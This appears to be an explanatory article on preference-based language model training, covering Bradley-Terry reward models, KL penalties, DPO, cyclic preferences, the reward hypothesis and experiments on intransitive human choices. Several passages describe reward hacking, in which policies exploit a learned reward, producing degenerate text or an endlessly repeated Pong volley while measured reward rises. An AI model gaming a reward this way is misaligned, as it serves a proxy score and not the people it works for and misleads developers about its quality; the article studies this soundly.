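# Reward hacking and the limits of scalar rewards in preference-based language model training

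## How do human comparisons become a single score?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Training on a large body of internet text makes it fluent and teaches it many facts, but a model trained only this way often ignores instructions, makes up facts or produces offensive text. Developers therefore train it further using human preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers that the model has written, and a second network learns from their choices to give any answer a single number, called the reward. The model is then trained to produce answers with higher rewards.

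Reducing many human judgments to a single score can go wrong in at least two ways. People's preferences may follow a pattern that no assignment of scores to answers can reproduce. The learned score is also only an estimate of what people want, so a model trained to raise it may produce answers that score well but help no one, which researchers call reward hacking. Where these problems arise depends on how the score is produced.

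### Collecting comparisons

Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on example answers that people wrote. They then have it write two or more answers to the same prompt and ask a person, the labeler, which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of answers from several models. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The labeler preferred the second answer. The training data contain only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, so they don't show whether the labeler cared about accuracy, length, tone or the note of caution.

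Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Comparing answers is also easier than writing a good one, and it works where no correct answer exists. Lambert's example, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Some labeling forms let people mark how much better one answer is, but Lambert says most developers still reduce the result to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

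Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The comparisons were noisy, with two labelers agreeing about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had only one labeler each, to save money, so the data seldom show whether other people would have chosen differently.

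### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r(y). To connect such numbers to people's choices, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, it assumes that

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

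The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a model of how people choose. In this model, a person perceives each answer's worth as its true score plus a random disturbance, and picks the answer that seems better. If the disturbances are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. Under this model, quality has a single scale, and every departure from it is noise.

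Fitting the model means finding scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)),

and training lowers its average over the whole dataset. Say that the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1, the predicted chance of the labeler's actual choice is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. Had the labeler chosen Zuma, the loss would have been −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31. In the first case training widens the gap a little, with a force proportional to 0.27, the probability that the model had given to the choice that did not happen. In the second case it narrows the gap, and pushes almost three times as hard.

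If 75 of 100 labelers prefer answer y in a pair, the loss on that pair is lowest when the score gap equals log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10, the logarithm of the odds. The score gap therefore reflects how often one answer wins, and the scores carry no other information about quality. The fit is the same whether each of the 100 labelers wavers and picks y three times in four, or 75 firmly prefer y and 25 just as firmly prefer the other answer.

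The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues chose one by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged zero. The formula also requires score gaps to add up. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C must be 2.20, and the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, regardless of how often labelers prefer A when they compare the two directly.

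Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human choices by splitting their labelers into five groups and training models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72% of the time and those of labelers in the excluded group 70% of the time. This is about as often as one labeler agreed with another, but the models still got more than a quarter of the choices wrong.

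### Training the policy against the score

Researchers call the language model in this stage the policy, written π, because it amounts to a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The model as it stood before preference training is the reference policy, π_ref. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E[r(y)] is the average reward of answers that the policy generates. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as the policy comes to favor answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The constant β sets the price of moving away.

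Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever answer has the highest score. But the reward model learned from ordinary answers, so its scores for strange text are unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, prints story continuations from a model trained without the penalty, and they consist of strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". Liu and colleagues explain the general reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that drifts too far can exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better.

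This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The optimal policy π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities for the prompt sum to one. This policy is optimal because the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where Z does not depend on the policy π and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*.

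The result depends heavily on β. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a plain one with reference probability 0.8 and a careful one with 0.2, and the reward model scores the careful one one point higher. The careful answer's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40 with β = 1, to 0.65 with β = 0.5, and to 0.9998 with β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, one point of reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 22,000, even if the reward model gave that point by mistake.

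Nobody can compute Z for a real language model because Z is a sum over every possible answer, so developers approach the solution step by step with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and shifts probability toward the better-scoring ones while limiting how much the policy changes at each step.

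### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, reads the exact solution backward. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The awkward constant Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the policy, the reference policy and the human choices:

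loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

The policy now replaces the reward model, and an answer's implied score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the implied gap in scores is 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14. That gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 53% for the preferred answer, so further training on the loss continues to widen it.

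In tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based training, and it is simpler and requires less computation. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, their formula can express every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO therefore makes the same assumption about preferences as ordinary RLHF, and it cannot represent patterns of preferences that a scalar reward cannot capture.

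### From backflips to chatbots

The procedure came out of work on simulated robots and video games. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which looked better. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behavior with no obvious scoring rule. The same experiments produced an early case of a policy exploiting a learned reward. When the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this.

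The move to text took a few years. After the experiments of 2019, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Evaluators chose the better of two summaries, a reward model learned to predict the log odds of their choice, and PPO used the reward model's scores to train the summarization model. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the procedure to the range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending, and named the resulting models InstructGPT. Their labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

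### Learned rewards in 2025 and 2026

Human preferences have since become one source of reward among several. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer automatically by comparing it with a known solution or running tests, so reinforcement learning on these tasks does not require a model of human preferences. They still use learned rewards for requests that no program can check. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an NVIDIA training stage that sends each sample to either a checking program or a reward model, depending on the task. NVIDIA also trains a specialist version of the model for chat, mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data, and uses it as one of several teachers for the final model. This specialist provided the training signal for 20% of the prompts in the first round of teaching and 30% in the second.

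Many developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) works through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness, and ranks them. Other developers have the reward model apply a rubric, a written list of criteria for the prompt at hand. These systems often still learn from human comparisons. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the rubric and another applies it, and both are trained to predict which of two answers a preference dataset marks as better.

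DeepSeek went further and dropped conventional scalar reward models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to check, the model under training also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations. This removes the separate network that outputs only a number, but the judge's verdict must still reach the policy as a score for each answer. NVIDIA's chat specialist is similar, since its reward is the average of the scores on individual criteria. The single score now comes after more reasoning, but it is still a proxy for quality, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for rubric rewards. All these recipes come from developers who publish their models' weights, so they are weak evidence of what the makers of closed models do.

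### Three questions about the score

Criticism of scalar rewards often runs together three questions that have separate answers.

Zeng and colleagues explain that a reward function assumes people can rank any two answers and that these rankings are transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If preferences form a cycle, no set of numbers can reproduce them, however much data the developers collect.

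When 75 labelers want one answer and 25 want another, as in the earlier example, a score gap of 1.10 represents their combined choices exactly, but a policy trained on that score may not preserve the split. If both answers start out equally probable, a policy with β = 1 gives the majority's answer 75% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds in favor of that answer become 59,049 to 1, and the minority's answer almost disappears. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in their own work, writing that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group whose members' views ought to weigh more.

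Optimizing a learned reward model can make answers worse even when a score could represent the underlying preferences exactly. A reward model trained on a few thousand choices by one person with perfectly consistent tastes will still overrate some answers it never saw. Training the language model to maximize this reward makes those answers more likely, until at some point the measured reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, are a separate problem, because no score fits them even when they are known exactly and there is no estimation error to exploit. A method that replaces the score with something more expressive could therefore handle cycles and still leave a flawed learned judge as easy to exploit as before.

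## Which preferences can no single score represent?

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70%, and C over A 90%. Scores that agreed with these majorities would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself.

A pattern like this could arise if A is the friendliest and least accurate answer, C is the most accurate and least friendly, and B is between them on both. Labelers who overlook small differences in accuracy would prefer A to B and B to C because of tone. But they would prefer C to A, because that difference in accuracy is too large to overlook.

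A group can also have cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the Condorcet paradox as an example. In it, one third of the labelers rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single score can represent these majority preferences, although one could represent any individual labeler's ranking.

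Disagreement among people with consistent rankings cannot by itself produce the 60, 70 and 90% majorities in the example. Each such person can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the percentages could add up to at most 200, but they add up to 220. If each labeler always answers the same comparison the same way, at least a fifth of them must have cyclic preferences. How often real people have such preferences is an empirical question, but no single score can represent the cycle, whatever its cause.

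### When can a score match the majorities?

Liu, Long and colleagues proved that if no comparison is an exact tie, some score agrees with every majority exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. The example has already shown that a cycle rules out a score. If there is no cycle and there are finitely many answers, at least one answer is unbeaten. Otherwise, one could start anywhere and keep moving from each answer to one that beats it, eventually returning to an answer already visited, which would form a cycle. The unbeaten answer gets the highest score, and repeating the process with the remaining answers scores the rest in descending order.

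Checking answers three at a time is enough to detect a cycle, because any set of answers with a cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose instead that the shortest cycle had four or more answers and began with y₁ beating y₂ and y₂ beating y₃. If y₃ beats y₁, these three answers form a shorter cycle. If y₁ beats y₃, leaving out y₂ makes a shorter cycle. Both cases contradict the assumption that the original cycle was the shortest.

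For this theorem, a score only has to give the majority's choice the higher number, by any margin. In the Bradley-Terry model, which developers actually fit, the size of the gap between two scores also determines the predicted win rate.

### Fitting Bradley-Terry to a cycle

A Bradley-Terry fit produces scores even when no scores can represent the preferences. If labelers compare all three pairs equally often, fitting the example gives about r(A) = 0, r(B) = 0.55 and r(C) = 0.69. These scores predict that A beats B 37% of the time, B beats C 47% of the time, and C beats A 67% of the time. Each prediction is about 23 percentage points too low. The fit reverses two of the three majorities, while ranking B first, C second and A third would reverse only one.

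A policy trained to maximize this score learns to choose C, which loses to B 70% of the time. A KL penalty reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the reference policy gives all three answers equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy gives C about 80% of the time and B nearly all the rest, so it still loses to B about 66% of the time. Each answer loses to one of the others, but a policy that mixes all three in the right proportions loses to none of them more than half the time. This is the idea behind the minimax winner.

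The choice of C follows from a general property of the fit. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proved it by setting the derivative of the training objective to zero. Take an answer z and an opponent y. The pair contributes

P(z beats y) · log σ(r(z) − r(y)) + P(y beats z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

to the log-likelihood that training maximizes. Its derivative with respect to r(z) is simply P(z beats y) − σ(r(z) − r(y)), the true win rate minus the predicted one. At the best fit these differences must cancel when averaged over the opponents that z meets:

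average of P(z beats y) = average of σ(r(z) − r(y)).

The fit can therefore be wrong about every pair, but it gets each answer's average win rate right. A's true win rates of 60% and 10% average 35%, and so do its predicted rates of 37% and 33%.

The ranking follows from this equation. If labelers compare answers drawn independently from one distribution, every answer is compared with the same mix of answers, including itself, against which its win rate is 50%. The right-hand side then grows as r(z) grows, so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. This average, called the Borda score after an 18th-century voting rule, is 35% for A, 55% for B and 60% for C in the example. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the two rankings match when pairs are sampled uniformly at random, and *Strategic Candidacy in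 Generative AI Arenas* (2026) adds that they can differ when some pairs are compared more often than others.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare reward-based training to choosing a Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. When three answers form a cycle, each beats exactly one other, so the Copeland rule leaves a three-way tie. But their formula adds up the margins of victory, which amounts to the Borda score when preference probabilities fall strictly between 0 and 1.

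### The scores depend on who plays whom

An answer's average win rate depends on which answers it is compared with. The table shows the Bradley-Terry fit for the same human preferences when labelers see the three answers in different proportions.

| Share of A, B and C among the sampled answers | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) | Highest score | That answer loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0.55 | 0.69 | C | B, 70% of the time |
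| 20%, 40%, 40% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.50 | B | A, 60% of the time |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0 | −0.12 | −0.65 | A | C, 90% of the time |

Any of the three answers can score highest, depending on the mix of answers in the sample. C leads because it easily beats A, but B overtakes it once A makes up less than two sevenths of the sample. When nearly all the answers are B, A scores highest because it beats B.

Munos and colleagues proved that the fitted scores depend on which responses are sampled whenever the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit exactly. If the model misjudges how often y beats y′, sampling y′ more often gives that error more weight in y's average win rate. The old scores no longer reproduce that average, so the fit has to change. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, found the same for chess-style ratings. Each schedule of matches leads to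 a single set of final ratings, but unless the true log odds of A beating B and of B beating C always sum to those of A beating C, some other schedule leads to different ratings.

Their proof uses schedules in which the pairs that meet form a tree, with only one path between any two players. With A, B and C, for example, labelers might compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The scores then fit both observed win rates exactly. A's lead over B is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 and B's lead over C is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so the model predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. The true figure is 10%, but the error can't be detected from the data.

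In RLHF, the answers that labelers compare usually come from some version of the policy. As training changes the policy, a new round of comparisons can produce a reward model that ranks a different answer highest, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A preference model, which takes both answers as input, would avoid this with unlimited data, because it would learn each pair's win rate separately and the frequency of a pair wouldn't affect the estimate. In practice data is limited, and a neural network will still predict win rates more accurately for familiar kinds of answers than for rare ones.

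### Consistent preferences that the fit gets wrong

The Bradley-Terry model can also fail to represent preferences that contain no cycle. As the 75%, 75% and 90% example showed, the model requires the log odds to add up along a chain of comparisons, a much stronger condition than transitivity. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three players, here called X, Y and Z. X beats each of the others with probability γ, and Y beats Z with probability δ. Both probabilities are above one half, so the order X, Y, Z agrees with every majority.

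Now let γ be 55% and δ be 95%. X wins 55% of its comparisons on average, Y wins 70% and Z wins 25%. With equal sampling, the usual Bradley-Terry fit therefore scores Y above X, although X beats Y and a suitable score exists. The same error occurs whenever γ is less than (1 + δ)/3, which is 65% when δ is 95%.

The mistake can also come from answers that nobody would choose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a favorite color. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue, so blue wins. Then green becomes an option. The three who prefer blue rank green last, and the other two rank it between red and blue. Nobody's preference between red and blue has changed, but across all the pairwise votes red now gets seven, blue six and green two. A policy trained hard on the resulting score would answer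 red. In the same way, a reward model's choice between two good answers can depend on which bad answers were in the training data.

Ranking by average wins can be reasonable. Y loses narrowly to X but beats Z far more reliably than X does, and a developer might want the answer that does best against a typical alternative. But then the choice of alternatives is part of the objective, and in ordinary RLHF that choice is a by-product of how the developers sampled their data.

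### Two numbers per answer

Giving each answer two numbers instead of one is already enough to represent the cycle exactly. Bertrand and colleagues study a rule, known as a disc game, in which answer i has a pair of numbers (u, v) and

P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ).

For example, A can be given the vector (1, 0), B (0, 0.41) and C (−2.09, −2.20). The expression in brackets is then 0.41 for A against B, 0.85 for B against C and 2.20 for C against A, which correspond to win rates of about 60%, 70% and 90%. Two numbers per answer are always enough for three answers, provided that no win rate is exactly 0% or 100%, but larger sets may need more. The General Preference Model, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes it, applies the same idea to language models. A network turns each answer into a vector, and swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the comparison.

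Such vectors can predict which of two answers people will prefer, but they don't identify a best answer the way the highest scalar score does. When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best answer, so a more expressive model also needs a new training objective.

### When the score is exact but the average misleads

A score can reproduce every win rate between answers and still rank policies differently than the win rates do. Munos and colleagues give three answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃, the scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and assume the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Then y₂ beats y₁ 90% of the time, y₃ beats y₁ 67% of the time, and y₂ beats y₃ 82% of the time. If the choice of policy is unrestricted, the best policy always gives y₂, whether the goal is to maximize expected reward or win rate.

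Now suppose that the policy must give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. It can mix them, with 2/3 on y₁ and 1/3 on y₂, or avoid both and always give y₃. The mixture earns an average reward of (log 9)/3 ≈ 0.73 and y₃ earns log 2 ≈ 0.69, so maximizing reward selects the mixture. But y₃ beats the mixture with probability

2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 2/11 = 50/99,

slightly more than half. The two measures disagree because a score lead can grow without limit and a win rate stops at 100%. The high score of y₂ lifts the mixture's average reward, but it can win only the third of the comparisons in which it appears.

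More lopsided preferences give a larger margin than 50 to 49. Suppose y₃ beats y₁ 80% of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 99.9% of the time, and the mixture contains four parts y₁ to one part y₂. The mixture still has a higher average reward than y₃, by about 0.27, but y₃ beats it 64% of the time.

A KL penalty has an effect similar to that of this artificial-looking constraint, because it penalizes some mixtures of answers much less than others. Munos and colleagues point out that strongly penalizing departures from a 2-to-1 reference mix of y₁ and y₂ would produce nearly the same choice.

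Restricting the choice of policies can create a cycle among them even when preferences between individual answers contain no cycle. In another of their examples, the answers are the numbers 1 to 9 and the larger number always wins. The first policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, the second from 1, 6 and 8, and the third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second five times out of nine on average. The second beats the third, and the third beats the first, also five times out of nine. A policy that always answered 9 would beat all three, so the cycle matters only if training cannot reach such a policy.

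### Preferences about whole sequences

In reinforcement learning, an agent often takes many actions, receives a reward after each one, and tries to maximize the sum. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. Markov rewards can't represent every consistent set of preferences.

A reward that scores each word separately cannot represent a preference for consistent spelling. An essay may use American or British spelling, but it should not mix them. Suppose two consistent essays use "color" with "favorite" and "colour" with "favourite", while two inconsistent essays use "color" with "favourite" and "colour" with "favorite". Both pairs of essays contain the same four words, so they have the same total reward, and the reward cannot rank each consistent essay above each inconsistent one. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate a 2021 theorem that in any finite environment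 of the standard kind, there is some way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no Markov reward can express.

Swamy and colleagues tested a preference of this sort in simulated control tasks. The agent had to collect as much reward as possible in the first three quarters of a run while keeping its total in the last quarter below a threshold. The value of an action therefore depended on when it happened and what came before and after it.

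A standard reward model scores the entire answer, so it can penalize mixed spelling. If developers score each step or conversation turn in isolation, the model can't penalize inconsistencies between them, but scoring the whole sequence fixes this. It doesn't help with cyclic preferences, because the answers being compared are already complete.

### The case for a single score

Defenders of scalar rewards can appeal to a central result of decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries, which give each of several outcomes with a known probability. A policy is such a lottery over answers. Their theorem requires four axioms:

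- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: this rules out cycles such as the one in the example.
- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, and the same holds for any other odds.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

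A person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function assigns each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. So anyone who accepts the axioms as requirements on a goal must accept that the goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected value of a scalar.

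*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) extended this result to agents that act over time. The reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. If preferences over histories satisfy the four axioms, we can always construct a reward by taking the change in the history's utility at each step, though this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

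For a Markov reward they need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that adding the same step t at the start of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Utility then takes the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

They proved that the five axioms are necessary and sufficient, and formalized the theorem in the proof checker Lean. The spelling example breaks the fifth axiom because beginning with "colour" instead of "color" reverses the preference between "favorite" and "favourite", which no factor between 0 and 1 can do.

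On this view, the cycle among A, B and C is a defect in the preferences. Someone with these preferences could start with A, pay a little to exchange it for C, pay again to exchange C for B, and pay once more to get A back. Bowling and colleagues consider cyclic preferences incompatible with any coherent goal. They also separate goals from behavior, so people's inconsistent choices in experiments don't by themselves show that their goals are inconsistent.

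The other axioms exclude some goals that developers might reasonably want. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward cannot represent goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. Someone who cannot rank justice against mercy, but isn't indifferent between them, violates the completeness axiom.

Hard limits can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with an agent that must keep the average of a second reward above zero. For a chatbot, the rule might be to help as much as possible while giving harmful answers at most 1% of the time. If policy P is harmless and moderately helpful, and policy Q is very helpful but harmful 2% of the time, the rule favors P because Q exceeds the limit. If half of each policy's answers are then replaced with harmless refusals, Q's harm rate falls to 1%, and the rule favors Q because it is still more helpful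 than P. No fixed score for individual answers can express this rule, even though its preferences contain no cycle.

The theorem applies less well to RLHF than its generality suggests. Lambert argues that preference labels satisfy essentially none of its conditions, because preferences drift, depend on how a question is framed, and combine several qualities in one choice. The theorem also concerns a single decision-maker. In the Condorcet paradox, each voter can satisfy every axiom even though the majority preference does not.

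A developer could still give the system a coherent goal by deciding how much weight each person's utility should have. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a score fitted by least squares to people's reported utilities would converge to their average utility. Comparison data doesn't include those utilities, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to it ranks by Borda score instead.

If the Bradley-Terry assumption does hold, a scalar reward makes very efficient use of comparisons. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved that when choices depend on a hidden reward through a known formula, such as the logistic function, ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can find a nearly optimal policy from comparisons. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward is, and does not grow with the amount of experience the algorithm needs. But the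 formula has to be known, because even with only two candidate formulas, the same comparisons can be compatible with different best policies. Comparisons that always favor the better answer are also insufficient, because they show the order of the answers but not the distances between them, and choosing between a safe answer and a gamble depends on those distances.

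## Are human preferences really cyclic?

A single score cannot represent cyclic preferences, but this matters in practice only if people have them. Swamy and colleagues believe they do, arguing that reward models assume a consistency that psychologists have not found in individuals and that is even less likely when developers pool many people's choices. For individuals they cite a 1969 psychology experiment and a 1970 work by Martin Gardner, and for groups a 1954 paper. Munos and colleagues cite the Gardner work for a set of dice that beat one another in a circle. It is not about people, so the argument depends on the other two sources.

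### One person's choices

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles. He started from a simple rule for choosing between options that differ in two respects. The chooser goes by the more important respect unless the options differ only slightly in it, and then goes by the other. For example, an employer might hire the more intelligent of two applicants, but treat IQ scores within three points of each other as equal and go by experience instead. The labelers imagined earlier, who overlooked small differences in accuracy but not large ones, were following the same rule.

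Tversky's first experiment used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but was 1/24 more likely to win, so e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw each probability only as the shaded part of a disc, which made neighboring gambles hard to tell apart. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and the eight whose choices leaned toward the predicted pattern came back for five weekly sessions. Each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with unrelated gambles mixed in to keep the students from remembering their earlier choices.

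The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight students had a cycle in their majority choices, and the cycle was statistically significant by Tversky's test for five of them. One student explained afterward that they chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles, because the probabilities differed so little, and the better odds between distant ones. The student was asked whether this could lead to inconsistent preferences and replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

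In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Among the 15 students who passed a similar screening, 31% of all sets of three applicants produced a cycle. About 20% would have produced one if the students had consistent majority preferences and varied only at random.

Tversky wrote that he was testing whether reliable cycles can be produced and under what conditions, not whether human preferences are transitive in general. The cycles depended a good deal on the gambles. Of 36 other students, whom he had not screened, 13 showed the predicted pattern in a short test with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the gaps in probability.

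### Cycles or changes of mind?

Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected that someone can appear cyclic by this rule without ever having a cyclic preference. Their example is a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the meeting place nearest to her classroom. Her rankings on the three days match those of the three groups in the Condorcet paradox, so over a term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

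Regenwetter and colleagues proposed a different test. If a person has a consistent ranking at every moment, however often it changes, the three choice rates around a cycle can add up to at most 200%. Tversky's first student chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, which makes 215%. But with 20 choices per pair, a small excess like this can easily arise by chance, and the full test for this student gave a p-value of 0.34. Only one of the eight students exceeded the limits significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding two new sets of gambles, and again found one person with significant violations. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly chosen violations, so it was not especially weak.

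The psychologist Michael Birnbaum disputes this test as well, because choice rates alone cannot show what a person prefers at any one time. Suppose someone has a cyclic preference a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third of the time, and the consistent ranking X, Y, Z the rest of the time. That person chooses X over Y 67% of the time, Y over Z 67% and Z over X 33%, which passes both tests even though the preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time. But a person who always ranks them X, Y, Z can fail this test by making mistakes. If they err on 10% of the first two comparisons and 30% of the third, the three rates add up to 210%, which is too high to pass.

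To estimate how often people err, Birnbaum asks them the same question twice within a short session and treats any reversal as an error. If a person errs with probability e on each answer, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20%. Once the error rates are known, the patterns that people repeat show how many of them have truly cyclic preferences.

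In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) used this method to test 417 students on Tversky's gambles and 327 others on a version with prizes 100 times as large. For gambles a, c and e, only ten students in the first group and two in the second gave the same cycle both times. An estimated 5% or so of the first group and 1% of the second had truly cyclic preferences. The estimate for the first group was 3% in a model that allowed some students to be more careless than others. These students saw the probabilities as numbers. In a follow-up that showed the probabilities only as pie charts, cycles were slightly more common but still rare.

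Other gambles produce more cycles. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, used sets such as the following, in which each gamble pays one of three equally likely prizes:

- X: 15, 15 or 3 pounds
- Y: 10 pounds every time
- Z: 27, 5 or 5 pounds

Gamble X pays more than gamble Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than gamble Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is a cycle. In one study of such gambles, 22 people each answered every question 60 times over 30 sessions, and 7 of them showed significant cyclic preferences at least part of the time. In an earlier study of 100 people with the same kind of gambles, about 11% of preferences followed this cycle and about 18% followed the opposite one. Pooling these people's choices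 would largely cancel out the two cycles.

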